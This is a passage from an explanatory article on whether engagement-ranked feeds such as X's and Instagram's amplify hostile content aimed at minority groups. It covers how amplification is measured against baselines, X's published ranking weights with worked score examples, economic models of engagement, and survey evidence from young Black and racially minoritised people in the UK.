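# Do engagement-ranked feeds amplify hostile content aimed at minority groups?

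## What a ranked feed is and how amplification is measured

Most large social media platforms, including Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and X, show each user an engagement-ranked feed. Software predicts how likely the user is to like, share, reply to or keep watching each post, and puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top. Many people from minority groups complain that these feeds keep showing them racist and otherwise hostile posts, even after they ask for something else. For *Youth, Race and Social Media*, Woodger, Thompson and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed Black and racially minoritised people aged 16 to 24 across the UK, with funding from Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook. A young person in a focus group in Tottenham, north London, said of the platforms, "when you put 'Not interested' you'll still show me it again."

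The complaint combines three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The first is that people in minority groups see a lot of hostile content, meaning posts that attack, threaten, demean or stereotype people for their race, ethnicity, religion, migration status, sexuality or gender identity. The second is that the ranking causes them to see more of these posts than they would under some other ordering. The third is that users cannot make the feed stop showing them these posts, even when they tell it to stop.

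People who complain about hostile content rarely distinguish how much of it they see from how much the ranking adds, and some researchers don't either. In Goldsmiths' *'Racism is now routine'*, the university's 2026 account of a follow-up study, Naomi Thompson says both that young people meet racist material throughout the day and that such content "is being amplified algorithmically". The study consisted of focus groups and interviews with Londoners aged 17 to 25. People can describe what appears on their phones, but they can't see what a different ordering would have shown them.

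The ranking of the main feed could be responsible for only part of the exposure reported in the 2025 survey, even if that exposure is as bad as the survey suggests. Of the 809 young people surveyed, 95% had encountered violent or abusive racial content on social media, and 56% encountered it at least once a week. But 30% had received racist private messages, which feed ranking does not select, and 73% had seen racist comments under other people's posts. On Facebook, a separate system orders the comments, according to Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking*.

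The claim about control depends on what the platform says its button will do. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* states that after a user presses "Not Interested", the system stops showing posts from that author and "will attempt to demote similar content". The control failed if the post that came back in Tottenham was by the same author, but if it was a similar post by someone else, the control may have worked as Meta describes and still been of little use to the user.

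### How software puts a feed together

Meta has published outlines of the two systems that fill Instagram's main feed. *Instagram Feed AI system*, in its June 2026 version, describes the one that handles posts from accounts the user follows. The system gathers the available posts and removes any that break the platform's rules. A lightweight model narrows these to about 700. Further models then predict whether the user would comment on each post, like it, send it to a friend, spend time on it or skip it. The system uses these predictions to calculate a relevance score for about 500 posts and sorts them by score, with some adjustment to keep a mix of photos, videos and other formats.

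The other system does similar work on public posts from strangers. The user's feed combines the two streams with advertisements. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers, describes the last stage of ranking, which scores a few hundred candidates at each request, essentially by adding up weighted predictions of engagement. X's "For You" feed similarly retrieves posts from followed accounts and from strangers, then ranks and filters them, according to the notes to the published code in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*.

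X released that code in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), but researchers still have to look at what the feed shows to learn whether it favours hostile posts. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained why in an article for the Knight First Amendment Institute when Twitter, as X was then called, made an earlier release in 2023. He pointed out that the models learn how to rank from records of users' behaviour. Twitter could release neither the records nor the trained models without violating users' privacy, so outsiders could not run the system to find out why a given tweet reached a given person. Reach also depends on how users respond, so it can't be calculated from the numbers in the code. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, for example, but their reach might have less than doubled or more than quadrupled.

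Moderation determines whether a post may stay on the platform, while ranking determines how prominently a permitted post appears, and to whom. The two overlap. Meta either removes content that it predicts to be objectionable or ranks it lower, and Narayanan observed that platforms were increasingly choosing to demote posts quietly rather than remove them. A racist post may appear on someone's screen because the rules allow it, or because the rules forbid it and the moderation system missed it. Its presence doesn't show that the ranking favoured it, and the ranking may even have lowered it, but not enough to keep it from being seen.

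### Amplification needs a baseline

Exposure is the appearance of a post on a user's screen, for any reason. Amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking system gives to some type of post, compared with a baseline that must be specified. In *Lecture II* (2024), one of the philosopher Seth Lazar's two objections to the word is that it presupposes a baseline that is hard to define. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, were not convinced that lawmakers should use the term in statutes.

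The most common baseline is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. When Twitter introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the old chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared that group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They counted a tweet as encountered when at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. An amplification of 0% means that a tweet reached the same share of people in both groups, and 100% means that it reached twice the share in the ranked group. In Canada, tweets by Liberal legislators scored 43% and tweets by Conservatives 167%. The researchers studied politicians and news outlets, and they mentioned hate speech only as a subject for future work.

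Later audits often apply the same idea to the share of posts of some type in each feed:

amplification = (rate in the ranked feed ÷ rate in the baseline feed) − 1

Suppose 4 of every 100 posts in a chronological feed are hostile, compared with 6 of every 100 in the ranked feed. Amplification is then 6 ÷ 4 − 1 = 0.5, or +50%, and the user sees two more hostile posts per hundred. Both descriptions are correct, but they give very different impressions. The table compares this invented example with two real ones from *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), in which accounts run by a language model browsed both of X's feeds.

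| Type of post | Per 100 posts, chronological | Per 100 posts, ranked | Amplification | Extra posts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile (invented example) | 4 | 6 | +50% | 2 |
| Toxic on X (Morosini and colleagues) | 3.9 | 5.4 | +39% | 1.5 |
| Political on X (Morosini and colleagues) | 38.0 | 43.4 | +14% | 5.4 |

Toxic posts had by far the larger percentage change, while political posts had by far the larger change in number. The same absolute change produces a larger ratio when the baseline is small, and hostile content usually has a small baseline. When the baseline is zero, the ratio is undefined. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), a study of X, avoids this by adding one to both the numerator and the denominator. An author who appears once per thousand tweets in one set of feeds and never in the other then scores +100%.

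A small difference per hundred posts can still matter. Someone who scrolls past 300 posts a day would see six more hostile ones in the invented example, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* argues that any amplification of overtly harmful content is undesirable in an absolute sense. To judge an amplification figure, a reader needs to know the baseline rate as well as the percentage, and what the study counted. Huszár and colleagues counted people reached, so if a ranked feed keeps people scrolling for longer, that alone could raise the figure for almost every kind of tweet. Comparing the hostile share of posts in each feed would not capture the longer scrolling, although the user would see more hostile posts because of it.

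A more serious problem with using the ratio to judge ranking is that the ranked and chronological feeds differ in their pools of posts as well as their order, because only the ranked feed includes posts from strangers. In the invented example, suppose that 4% of posts from the accounts a user follows are hostile, and that 8% of posts from strangers are. A feed that mixed the two equally in random order, with no scoring, would contain 6 hostile posts per hundred, compared with 4 in the chronological feed, so its amplification would be +50%. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio measures the full change from switching feeds and does not isolate the effect of ranking. The full change is useful to a user deciding which tab to open, but it is not enough to show whether predicting engagement favours hostility.

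The chronological feed also gives a skewed picture of what people want to see, because an account that posts every few minutes will fill it. Smitha Milli and colleagues, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), found that this made Twitter's chronological timeline open to spam in a way that the engagement-based one was not. Ranking also affects the comparison group, because people on Twitter's chronological feed still saw what people on the ranked feed had found and passed along. Huszár and colleagues expected this to shrink the measured difference, so their figures probably understate the true effect.

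Other studies use different baselines, which changes what they measure. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, compared what volunteers saw on their timelines with what the accounts they followed had posted, and found that the ranking favoured toxic tweets. This comes closer to isolating the effect of selection, because it shows which of the available posts the system picked. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* compared partisan test accounts with politically balanced ones, which shows how a feed adapts to its user but cannot detect a bias present in every user's feed.

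Random selection can produce odd results as a comparison, even though it seems neutral. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) measured how much content with warnings several recommenders served, relative to each user's own history. On data from AO3, a fan-fiction archive, the recommender that picked works at random amplified such content most. It had no preference for that content, but it served more of it than readers had chosen for themselves. In the study's other dataset, random picks contained fewer warnings than users' histories did, so random selection appeared to suppress the same kind of content.

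The cleanest way to test a ranking signal is to remove only that signal and keep the pool of posts, the users and the moderation the same. Chen and colleagues ran live experiments of this type on Instagram. They compared versions of the feed that used neither, one or both of two forms of a predicted reaction, and judged them on business measures such as impressions. A similar experiment that counted hostile posts would come close to settling whether a signal amplifies them, but only the platform can switch its signals on and off.

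### Deciding which posts are hostile

All these calculations assume that researchers can tell hostile posts from harmless ones. Researchers do this with human raters, automatic toxicity scores or labels from a language model, and often combine these methods.

Human raters can weigh context, but they are slow. Morosini and colleagues collected more than 200,000 exposures and checked their language-model labels against 200 tweets that people had labelled by hand. Automated toxicity scoring is practical for a whole dataset. The best-known scores come from Google's Perspective tool, which gives a text a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a human moderator would be to flag it. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* gives Perspective's definition of a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. Researchers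 then choose the score at which a text counts as toxic. Morosini's team used a different scorer, Detoxify, with a cut-off of 0.5. Language models can follow a longer written definition, and the same team used one to identify political and polarising posts because ready-made classifiers did badly on tweets from the 2024 US election.

Any of these methods can miss hostility expressed in coded language. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*, describes commenters who praised the "Austrian artist", meaning Hitler, and drew swastikas out of emojis. A text scorer may not flag the phrase as rude, and a rater who does not know the code will not flag it either. The same feed included flattering video edits of Nazi soldiers, which a tool that analyzes only captions misses.

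A score based on words alone can also count harmless posts as abuse. For example, members of a group may use a reclaimed slur among themselves as a greeting or a joke. Young people in the Woodger and colleagues study complained that outsiders twist the meaning of terms Black people use, and a classifier trained on outsiders' judgements could make the same mistake. Posts that report racism are even harder to classify, because someone who quotes a racist message to condemn it has still posted the racist words. Participants also described the constant sharing of footage such as that of George Floyd's murder, much of it well meant, as overwhelming and frightening. Such posts do not attack anyone, so they fall outside the definition of hostile content above, but they probably account for some of the 95% who had encountered violent or abusive racial content.

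Whether these errors distort an amplification ratio depends on their type and on whether they are equally common in both feeds. In the earlier example, the ranked feed had 6 hostile posts per hundred, against 4 in the other feed. If a classifier catches only half of them in each feed, the counts become 3 and 2, and the difference is still +50%. If it catches them all but also wrongly flags two harmless posts per hundred in each feed, the counts become 8 and 6, and the difference drops to +33%. If it misses a larger share of the hostile posts in the ranked feed, for example because that feed contains more video or coded jokes, the measured amplification will be too low, and the error can't be detected from the result.

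Even a perfect toxicity score would not measure hostility to minorities, because Perspective's definition of toxicity does not specify a target group. Two football fans swearing at each other can score high, while a calmly worded post calling Muslims a threat to the nation may score low.

Partisan hostility is the other common substitute. Much of the research on out-group hostility, meaning hostility towards a group the author does not belong to, comes from the United States and treats the opposing political party as the out-group. This has some merit, since arguments about migration are part of party politics and are also used to express racism. Goldsmiths reports that narratives about migration were central to the racism young people described in 2026. But insults between Democrats and Republicans could double without any change in the number of posts attacking migrants or transgender people.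 Broader labels do not solve this problem. Morosini and colleagues had their language model sort polarising posts into political, religious, sexual, racial and other types, then pooled the types for analysis. Their definition also includes stories of victims and oppressors, so a post protesting against racism could be labelled polarising just as a racist post could.

Findings about toxicity and partisan anger would also apply to hostile content aimed at minorities if feeds favoured provocative posts equally, whoever they attacked. That is a reasonable guess, but testing it requires data on whom each post targeted and which users saw it.

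## Why ranking for engagement might favour hostile posts

Whether engagement ranking favours a hostile post depends on how much each kind of reaction counts. The common argument that it does assumes that hostile posts provoke reactions and that the software puts posts that provoke reactions at the top. The second assumption is only partly right, because people also react by muting, blocking and reporting, and a platform can count those reactions against a post. X has published the weight it gives each reaction.

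### How X scores a post

For each user and each candidate post, X's ranking model predicts the probability that the user will take each of a long list of actions. The "For You" feed combines these predictions by a rule that xAI sets out in its notes to the code:

score = sum, over all the actions, of (weight × predicted probability)

Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights. Pressing "Not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post have negative ones. The January 2026 release left out the sizes of the weights, as PPC Land pointed out at the time. X included them in a much larger release in August, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. An agency, Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, copied out the list. These are the weights that matter most for hostile posts:

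| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote (repost with a comment) | 5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Each second spent looking at the post | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a given user will take an action, not the number of other users who have taken it. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, as some readers of the code concluded by dividing 234 by 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code that its writer prepared with AI help, explains the mistake. Reports are very rare, so the model might predict a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a given user will report a given post. That lowers the score by 234 × 0.0001, or about 0.023, while a one-in-ten chance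 of a like raises it by 0.05. Rare actions have large weights partly because they would otherwise hardly affect the ranking.

If a thousand users report a post attacking Muslims, the formula doesn't subtract a thousand penalties. Their reports could still lower the post's ranking indirectly, by alerting moderators or by changing what the model learns to predict.

X adjusts the sum before it sorts the posts. It multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. When the user and the author of an original post follow each other, it raises the reply weight from 5 to 20. If the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, it moves the score into a narrow range just above zero, below the score of every post whose sum was not negative.

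### A worked example

Suppose the model is scoring two posts for the same user. The first is a pleasant photo that the user may well like but probably won't reply to. The second is a hostile post that the user is less likely to like but much more likely to reply to. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Action | Pleasant post | Hostile post |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.0500 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0100 |
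| Reply | 0.005 × 5 = 0.0250 | 0.04 × 5 = 0.2000 |
| Quote | none | 0.01 × 5 = 0.0500 |
| "Not interested" | 0.0005 × −43.2 = −0.0216 | 0.002 × −43.2 = −0.0864 |
| Report | none | 0.0001 × −234 = −0.0234 |
| **Score** | **0.053** | **0.150** |

The hostile post scores much higher than the pleasant one, even though the user is four times as likely to reject it with "Not interested" and only one-fifth as likely to like it. Most of its score comes from the 4% chance of a reply. If it comes from a stranger, its score falls to 0.113, still about twice the pleasant post's.

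Either of two small changes can reverse the order. If the pleasant post comes from a mutual follow, its reply term rises from 0.025 to 0.1 and its score to 0.128, which beats the hostile post from a stranger but not the same post from an account the user follows. Even without that mutual-follow boost, the pleasant post wins if the model puts the chance of "Not interested" on the hostile post at 0.5% instead of 0.2%, because the hostile post then scores only 0.021. The two posts tie when that chance is about 0.42%, and at about 0.55% the hostile post's score turns negative and it drops to the bottom.

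The formula can therefore raise or lower the post's ranking. In this example, the result depends on whether the model predicts that the user will reject the post two or five times in a thousand showings. That rate is hard to predict well for one person, because most users give the model few explicit signals to learn from, meaning deliberate instructions such as pressing "Not interested".

The weights also change. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) notes that the reply weight was 13.5 in the version Twitter published in 2023. With that reply weight and the other August weights, the hostile post would have stayed ahead of the pleasant one until the predicted chance of "Not interested" reached about 1.1%, a far higher threshold than under the August reply weight. X has since shifted the weights a little further against the hostile post. Peter Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM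 UPDATE*, a user's AI-assisted reading of each release, reports that by about the end of November 2026 the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the penalty for "Not interested" to 55.72, while the penalties for muting, blocking and reporting had stayed the same. If replies and quotes still count for 5, the hostile post now scores 0.129 and the pleasant one 0.068, or 0.143 from a mutual follow. The pleasant photo now wins only when it comes from a mutual follow and the hostile post doesn't. If both came from mutual follows, the hostile post would win easily, because the same bonus would apply to its much larger chance of a reply.

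### How anger can count as interest

The published weights have one entry for all replies, friendly or furious. If someone replies "this is a disgusting thing to say about my family", a model that learns from that person's behaviour will predict more replies to similar posts. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has conceded that this happened. He wrote in August 2026 that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content", in a response to research on ragebait covered in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. The remedy was the friendship bonus, which Bier called a "15x boost", but according to the readings of the code it adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the reply term four times as large.

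The same ambiguity affects other actions. People quote a post to recommend it or to denounce it. They copy a link to send a friend something funny, or to ask whether the friend has seen what someone is saying about them. Copying a link has the largest positive weight on the list, so even a 0.5% chance that a reader does so would add 0.1 to a hostile post's score, almost twice the pleasant post's total.

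Viewing time is even harder to interpret, because a person who stops scrolling in shock at a slur looks much the same in the record as a person who stops to enjoy a recipe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute article on the 2023 release, Arvind Narayanan was pleased to find that Twitter's formula did not seem to use implicit signals such as how long someone pauses on a post. He warned that optimising for them amplifies trashy content that people can't help staring at, even if they would never share it. X's current formula does use viewing time. On paper, an extra ten seconds of predicted viewing adds 10 × 0.004 = 0.04, nearly as much as the likes contribute to the pleasant post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions against reading that as a true exchange rate, because the result depends on how the model scales its predictions.

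Adding the predicted reactions into one score makes these ambiguities matter more. Li and Gao show that under any weighted sum, one kind of reaction can replace another at a fixed rate. In X's August version, a 4% chance of a reply offsets a 0.46% chance of "Not interested", regardless of the reply's content. Li and Gao focus on misinformation and sort reactions by effort, treating likes and reposts as fast, and replies and quotes as slow and thoughtful. Among posts about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46% for mainstream news. They propose holding back a post until the model predicts enough replies and quotes, which reduced the advantage of low-credibility posts in their simulations.

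That gate might have the opposite effect on hostile posts. In the worked example, replies and quotes contribute 0.25 to the hostile post's score and 0.025 to the pleasant one's, so the hostile post could pass a threshold that the pleasant one fails. An angry reply takes effort and may be thoughtful, but that doesn't mean its writer wants to see more posts like the one they answered.

### When people's behaviour misrepresents what they want

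Better labels for replies would not solve the whole problem. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that engagement can be a poor guide to people's preferences even when a platform has no bad motive. They model a platform whose only goal is its users' happiness. It can observe what users do, but not whether they are glad they did it.

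Users in the model impulsively want the next item whenever the current one is tempting, but they also weigh the whole session against other uses of their time. Both impulse and reflection affect how long they stay, so the platform can't tell from the length of a visit whether the content was valuable or hard to put down. If it keeps choosing whatever lengthens visits, it may make its users worse off without knowing it.

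Mathematically, some changes to the content raise both engagement and happiness, while others raise engagement but reduce happiness, so engagement is not always misleading. The result depends on how closely the tempting and valuable qualities of the available material are linked. In a feed of cookery videos, they may be closely linked. Hostile posts seem to tempt people without being valuable to them, since people can feel compelled to answer an insult and later wish they had never seen it. Economists would call the reply a revealed preference for such posts and the regret a stated preference against them.

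A reasonable objection is that stated preferences are not always the truer ones. A person may say they want less politics and still be glad to know that a local group is organising against a mosque. A Muslim user might look at hostile posts for the same reason that people read about burglaries in their street. The model allows for this because it lets the gap between impulse and considered preference vary with the content. Measuring the gap for hostile posts therefore requires asking people about particular posts they saw.

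### How a few enthusiasts can change everyone's feed

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model that doesn't involve anger or regret. In the model, a platform ranks news by popularity, and the most committed users can push the ranking towards extreme items.

Users in the model want to know something that has a true answer on a scale, such as how much good a vaccine does. Each user starts with a private impression of the answer, and both these impressions and the news items are scattered around the truth. Users arrive one after another and click on an item. Most prefer items on their own side of the question, and all are more likely to click on items near the top. They may then "highlight" the item they clicked on, which represents liking or sharing it. Users highlight only items close to their own position, and those with extreme positions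 are more likely to highlight than moderates.

The result rests on that last assumption. In the simplest version of the formula, the chance that a user is the type who highlights is

1 − e^(−z²/2)

where z is the user's distance from the centre, in standard deviations. For someone half a standard deviation out this is 12%, for someone one standard deviation out 39%, and for someone two standard deviations out 86%. People at the exact centre never highlight anything.

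A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click with a highlight adds 1 + η, where η is the extra weight the platform gives to highlights. The average click therefore adds 1 plus η times the share of clickers who highlight. Suppose 5% of those who click on a moderate item highlight it, compared with 30% for an extreme item. When η is 0, a click on either item adds 1. When η is 10, the average click adds 1.5 for the moderate item and 4 for the extreme one. The extreme item moves up the ranking and gets more clicks from everyone, including moderates, and some of those clicks come with highlights too.

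As η rises, people's clicks split from one cluster around the truth into two, one on each side. Total engagement, polarisation and the average distance between the truth and what people read all increase. A platform that maximises engagement would therefore choose a high η. Germano and colleagues propose taxing each highlight to lower it. They don't blame people's taste for agreeable news, because when η is zero, one user's likes don't affect what anyone else sees.

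Germano and colleagues tested the idea on a change that Facebook made in early 2018, when it gave shares and reactions more weight relative to clicks. In surveys from Italy and the United States, people who got their political information online, particularly from Facebook, became more likely than others to report extreme positions after the change, and more hostile towards the other political side. This is suggestive, but people who rely on Facebook for politics may have become more extreme and hostile relative to everyone else in 2018 for other reasons. Germano and colleagues also acknowledge that a randomised experiment on Facebook three months before the 2020 US election changed what people saw without significantly changing their political attitudes. They think this may be partly because the experiment was short.

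The model doesn't include minority groups or let users reject a post. Extreme items rise in it because people who agree with them like and share them, rather than because of angry replies. A plausible extension is that if the most prejudiced users are also the most active, their likes and shares could push racist posts into the feeds of people who would never endorse them. But in the model, giving more weight to the behaviour of like-minded users increases polarisation further because each side sees less of the other. By that logic, personalisation would keep much of the material racists like among racists and away from the people it attacks. For the extreme posts to reach their targets, the ranking has to be fairly impersonal, or the software has to wrongly classify the targets as interested in them.

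### Why a small group might fare worse

None of this theory deals with the position of a small group, so any explanation of how that mistake could happen is a hypothesis. The majority's reactions may dominate what the model learns. Suppose a post mocks a group that makes up 4% of its potential audience. Members of the group would press "Not interested" 5% of the times they saw it, and everyone else 0.1%. A model that couldn't tell who belonged to the group would predict the average for everybody, about 0.3%. With the other probabilities from the worked example, the post would score 0.109 for each user and rank above the pleasant photo in every feed. A model that predicted the correct 5% for members would rank it last in their feeds.

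Unlike the model in the example, X's model uses each person's own history, so it may learn that a particular user dislikes a particular kind of post. But it needs examples to learn from, and a user who scrolls past insults without pressing anything provides few. Learning is harder still when the insults are jokes or coded phrases that most people who see them find harmless. The classifiers that researchers use have the same difficulty.

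Hostile posts may also rank higher because members of the targeted group reply to them. People have more reason to reply to an attack on themselves than to an attack on strangers. If the model puts a member's chance of replying at 10% instead of 4%, the reply term alone adds 0.5 to the score, enough to cancel a 1.2% chance of "Not interested". The feed could then show more attacks to users who defend their community than to those who ignore the attacks.

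The search for candidate posts might add to the problem before any posts are scored. X finds posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by comparing a numerical profile of the user, based on their past engagement, with profiles of the posts. If these profiles mainly capture subject matter, the candidates for someone who likes posts about Sikh life could include posts attacking Sikhs. That would be less likely if the profiles mainly capture who engages with a post, because different people like the two kinds of post.

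A well-functioning personalised feed could instead show members of a targeted group less hostility than it shows everyone else. Members probably mute, block and report hostile authors more than other people do, and all of those actions count heavily against similar posts in their own feeds. X also removes posts by authors they have blocked or muted from the posts it considers for their feeds.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

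All these arguments hold only if hostile content increases engagement. It might not, if disgust makes people close the app. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited people to install a browser extension, which hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen part of the sample for six weeks.

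People who saw less toxicity spent less time on the platforms, saw fewer advertisements and engaged less by other measures. Their own posts also became less toxic. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found evidence that toxic content arouses curiosity and that what engages people and what is good for them don't always match, which fits the argument of Kleinberg and colleagues.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a correlation between angry posts and high reply counts. It means the toxic content itself was keeping people on the platforms, and a company that removed it would lose some advertising views, at least in the short term. The effect on what users wrote also suggests a feedback loop in which people who see more abuse write more of it, giving the feed more abuse to rank.

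The experiment is less informative about ranking and about minorities. The extension removed posts after the platforms had chosen them, whereas an Indian experiment gave some users a random feed. The extension experiment therefore shows that platforms gain from toxic content, but not that their ranking promotes it. And since toxicity scores don't depend on who is being attacked, most of the effect could have come from quarrels between political rivals. If so, a platform might lose very little by hiding attacks on minorities.

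### Why platforms might still push hate down

Six weeks is too short to measure what platforms have most reason to fear, which is that advertisers or users will leave. In November 2023 IBM, Apple, Disney and other companies stopped advertising on X after the campaign group Media Matters published screenshots of advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts, and after Elon Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform can keep raising engagement step by step until users decide, on reflection, that it isn't worth using and abruptly quit.

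X's code contains several measures that work against hostile posts. According to Foreground Digital, a filter for spam, abuse and similar problems removes some posts from strangers before ranking. By Mick's reading, a post that X has labelled as insulting people never appears in the "For You" feed of anyone who doesn't follow its author. In November 2026 X added a label for posts that fish for replies, and according to X's description, predicted replies no longer count towards the score of a post with this label. Mick could not confirm that this last measure was switched on. If X applied the label to the hostile post in the worked example, the post's sum would fall from 0.150 to −0.050 and it would drop to the bottom. But the label is meant for posts that solicit replies, and many racist posts get replies without asking for them.

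These measures work only when X recognises the hostility, and they are weaker for posts from accounts that the user follows. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 visibility checks that apply to strangers' posts but not to posts from followed accounts. The reasoning is that a mistaken removal does more harm when someone has asked to see the author. A hostile post from a football club or local news page that the user follows therefore faces fewer checks than the same words from a stranger.

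Advertisers' interests also differ from those of the people under attack. X's software sorts ranked posts by whether they are safe to place next to an advertisement, then arranges the feed so that advertisements appear only beside the safe ones. That can satisfy a company that doesn't want its logo next to a slur while leaving the slur a few posts further down. The threat of users leaving is also weak protection for a small group, because the group accounts for a small share of a platform's users and revenue. A company that looks only at totals could lose many of the group's members and barely notice, unless their friends left with them.

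## What people in targeted groups report seeing

Some of the young people Woodger and colleagues interviewed had taken breaks from social media because of the racism they saw there. Most survey respondents had stayed, and 87% of all respondents checked their accounts several times a day. Reports from users like these are the best evidence of how much hostile content reaches people in targeted groups and how it affects them, but much weaker evidence of why it reaches them.

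### The Goldsmiths study

Woodger's team, at Goldsmiths, University of London, collected its data in 2022 and 2023. It recruited most of its 809 survey respondents through paid advertisements on Instagram, which helps explain why 97% of them used Instagram. About half were Black, 43% were Asian, and 94% lived in England. Women made up 68% and men 20%, even after the team aimed extra advertisements at young men. Recruitment ended when Instagram stopped approving the advertisements because of an unspecified breach of its standards. After reading the hostile comments under the advertisements, the researchers suspected that people had reported the survey for being open only to minorities.

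The team also held focus groups and interviews with 110 people, recruited mainly through community organisations and universities. Of these, 85 had African or African-Caribbean heritage, so the quotations come from a less varied group than the percentages do. Meta's funding came as an independent research grant and doesn't appear to have softened the conclusions, which are very critical of platforms.

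When asked how often they saw violent or abusive racial content, 16% of respondents said every day, 38% at least once a week, 41% occasionally and 4% never. The daily and weekly answers add up to 54%, slightly below the 56% in the study's summary. The headline figure of 95% doesn't show that the most common answer was "occasionally".

The most common form of this content was comments under other people's posts, followed by videos and images of racial violence, which 62% had seen. Only 13% had received racist comments on their own posts. The university's news story about the study, Adamson's *Black and racially minoritised youth see online racist content*, mistakenly gives 13% as the share who saw racist posts in their own feeds. The difference matters because a racist post in someone's feed might be evidence about ranking, while abuse under their own post is evidence about who replies to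 them. *Identifying online racism*, a 2026 paper on Black adolescents in the United States, calls a direct attack on someone "individual" discrimination and watching others suffer it "vicarious" discrimination, which is the kind feeds mostly deliver.

Of the young people surveyed, 85% had reported racist content to a platform. Of everyone surveyed, 39% had reported content and received no response, 40% had received an unsatisfactory one, and only 6% (about one in 14 of those who reported) were satisfied. The most common reason for not always reporting was a belief that the platform would do nothing, and 23% said there was too much to report. One participant in Belfast thought posts about protests or Black Lives Matter were more likely to disappear than racist comments were.

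Respondents also reported effects on their lives offline. Fifty-eight percent said what they saw had harmed their sense of safety, and 52% said it had harmed their relationships with authority figures such as teachers and police. Answers on mental wellbeing were more mixed, with 42% reporting a negative effect, 40% a balance of good and bad, and 7% a positive one. Fifty-seven percent said racial content had a positive effect on friendships within their own racial group.

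These answers depend on people's memory of months or years of scrolling and on their own judgement of what caused what. Daily diaries rely less on memory. In *Adolescents’ Daily Race-Related Online Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes*, a team led by Brendesha Tynes of the University of Southern California (USC) surveyed Black American adolescents every day. The adolescents reported close to three negative race-related experiences online per day, and about as many positive ones. Those who encountered more online racism had more symptoms of anxiety and depression the next day. This order makes it less likely that low mood led them to notice more racism, although a grim news story lasting several days could have caused both the racism and the symptoms. The negative experiences also included videos of traumatic events, so not all of them were hostile posts.

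### Distress from posts that attack nobody

Such videos were a large part of what troubled the young people in the British study. Of those surveyed, 96% had come across content about police brutality, and many of the people who shared it sided with the victims. A participant in West Norwood, south London, said that people share each clip hoping someone will act, but that the result was "a constant sea of injustice against black people". Participants in Warwick said that the images added to their trauma and achieved nothing.

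Not all participants wanted to see fewer posts about racism. Such posts had helped some participants in Cardiff and Belfast, who were a small minority in their schools, to see their bad experiences with teachers or police as racism rather than a personal failing.

Removing every racist post from a platform would not end this distress. An engagement-ranked feed would be likely to keep showing the footage, because people react to it sincerely. In a survey, 52% of respondents said they mainly responded to the racial topic they saw most often by liking, commenting on or sharing other people's posts, while 7% mainly scrolled past. That topic was often Black Lives Matter, so the 52% figure doesn't measure how many people engaged with racists, but it does mean that many respondents were regularly giving the software evidence of interest in posts about race.

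### How users try to steer their feeds

People in the focus groups described learning to scroll past unwanted material and trying to change what their feeds showed. The Tottenham participant who pressed "Not interested" complained that the material came back. One young woman kept clicking on advertisements for holidays in Devon, where she had no wish to go, to push her feed towards something dull. Someone in the Warwick group had followed several accounts that post pictures of country cottages and regularly unfollowed others. After the change, looking at Instagram left this person feeling "ah, that was nice".

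These experiences are compatible. Pressing "Not interested" rejects a post, but the system still chooses what replaces it, perhaps from much the same posts. Following new accounts gives the system different posts to show, and unfollowing old ones removes a source of posts. But the Warwick participant had also stopped reading posts closely and was using Instagram more casually, and either change could have made the experience more pleasant. Nobody recorded these feeds before and after the changes. Participants' memories can't establish whether a button works, so researchers have tested "Not interested" under controlled conditions.

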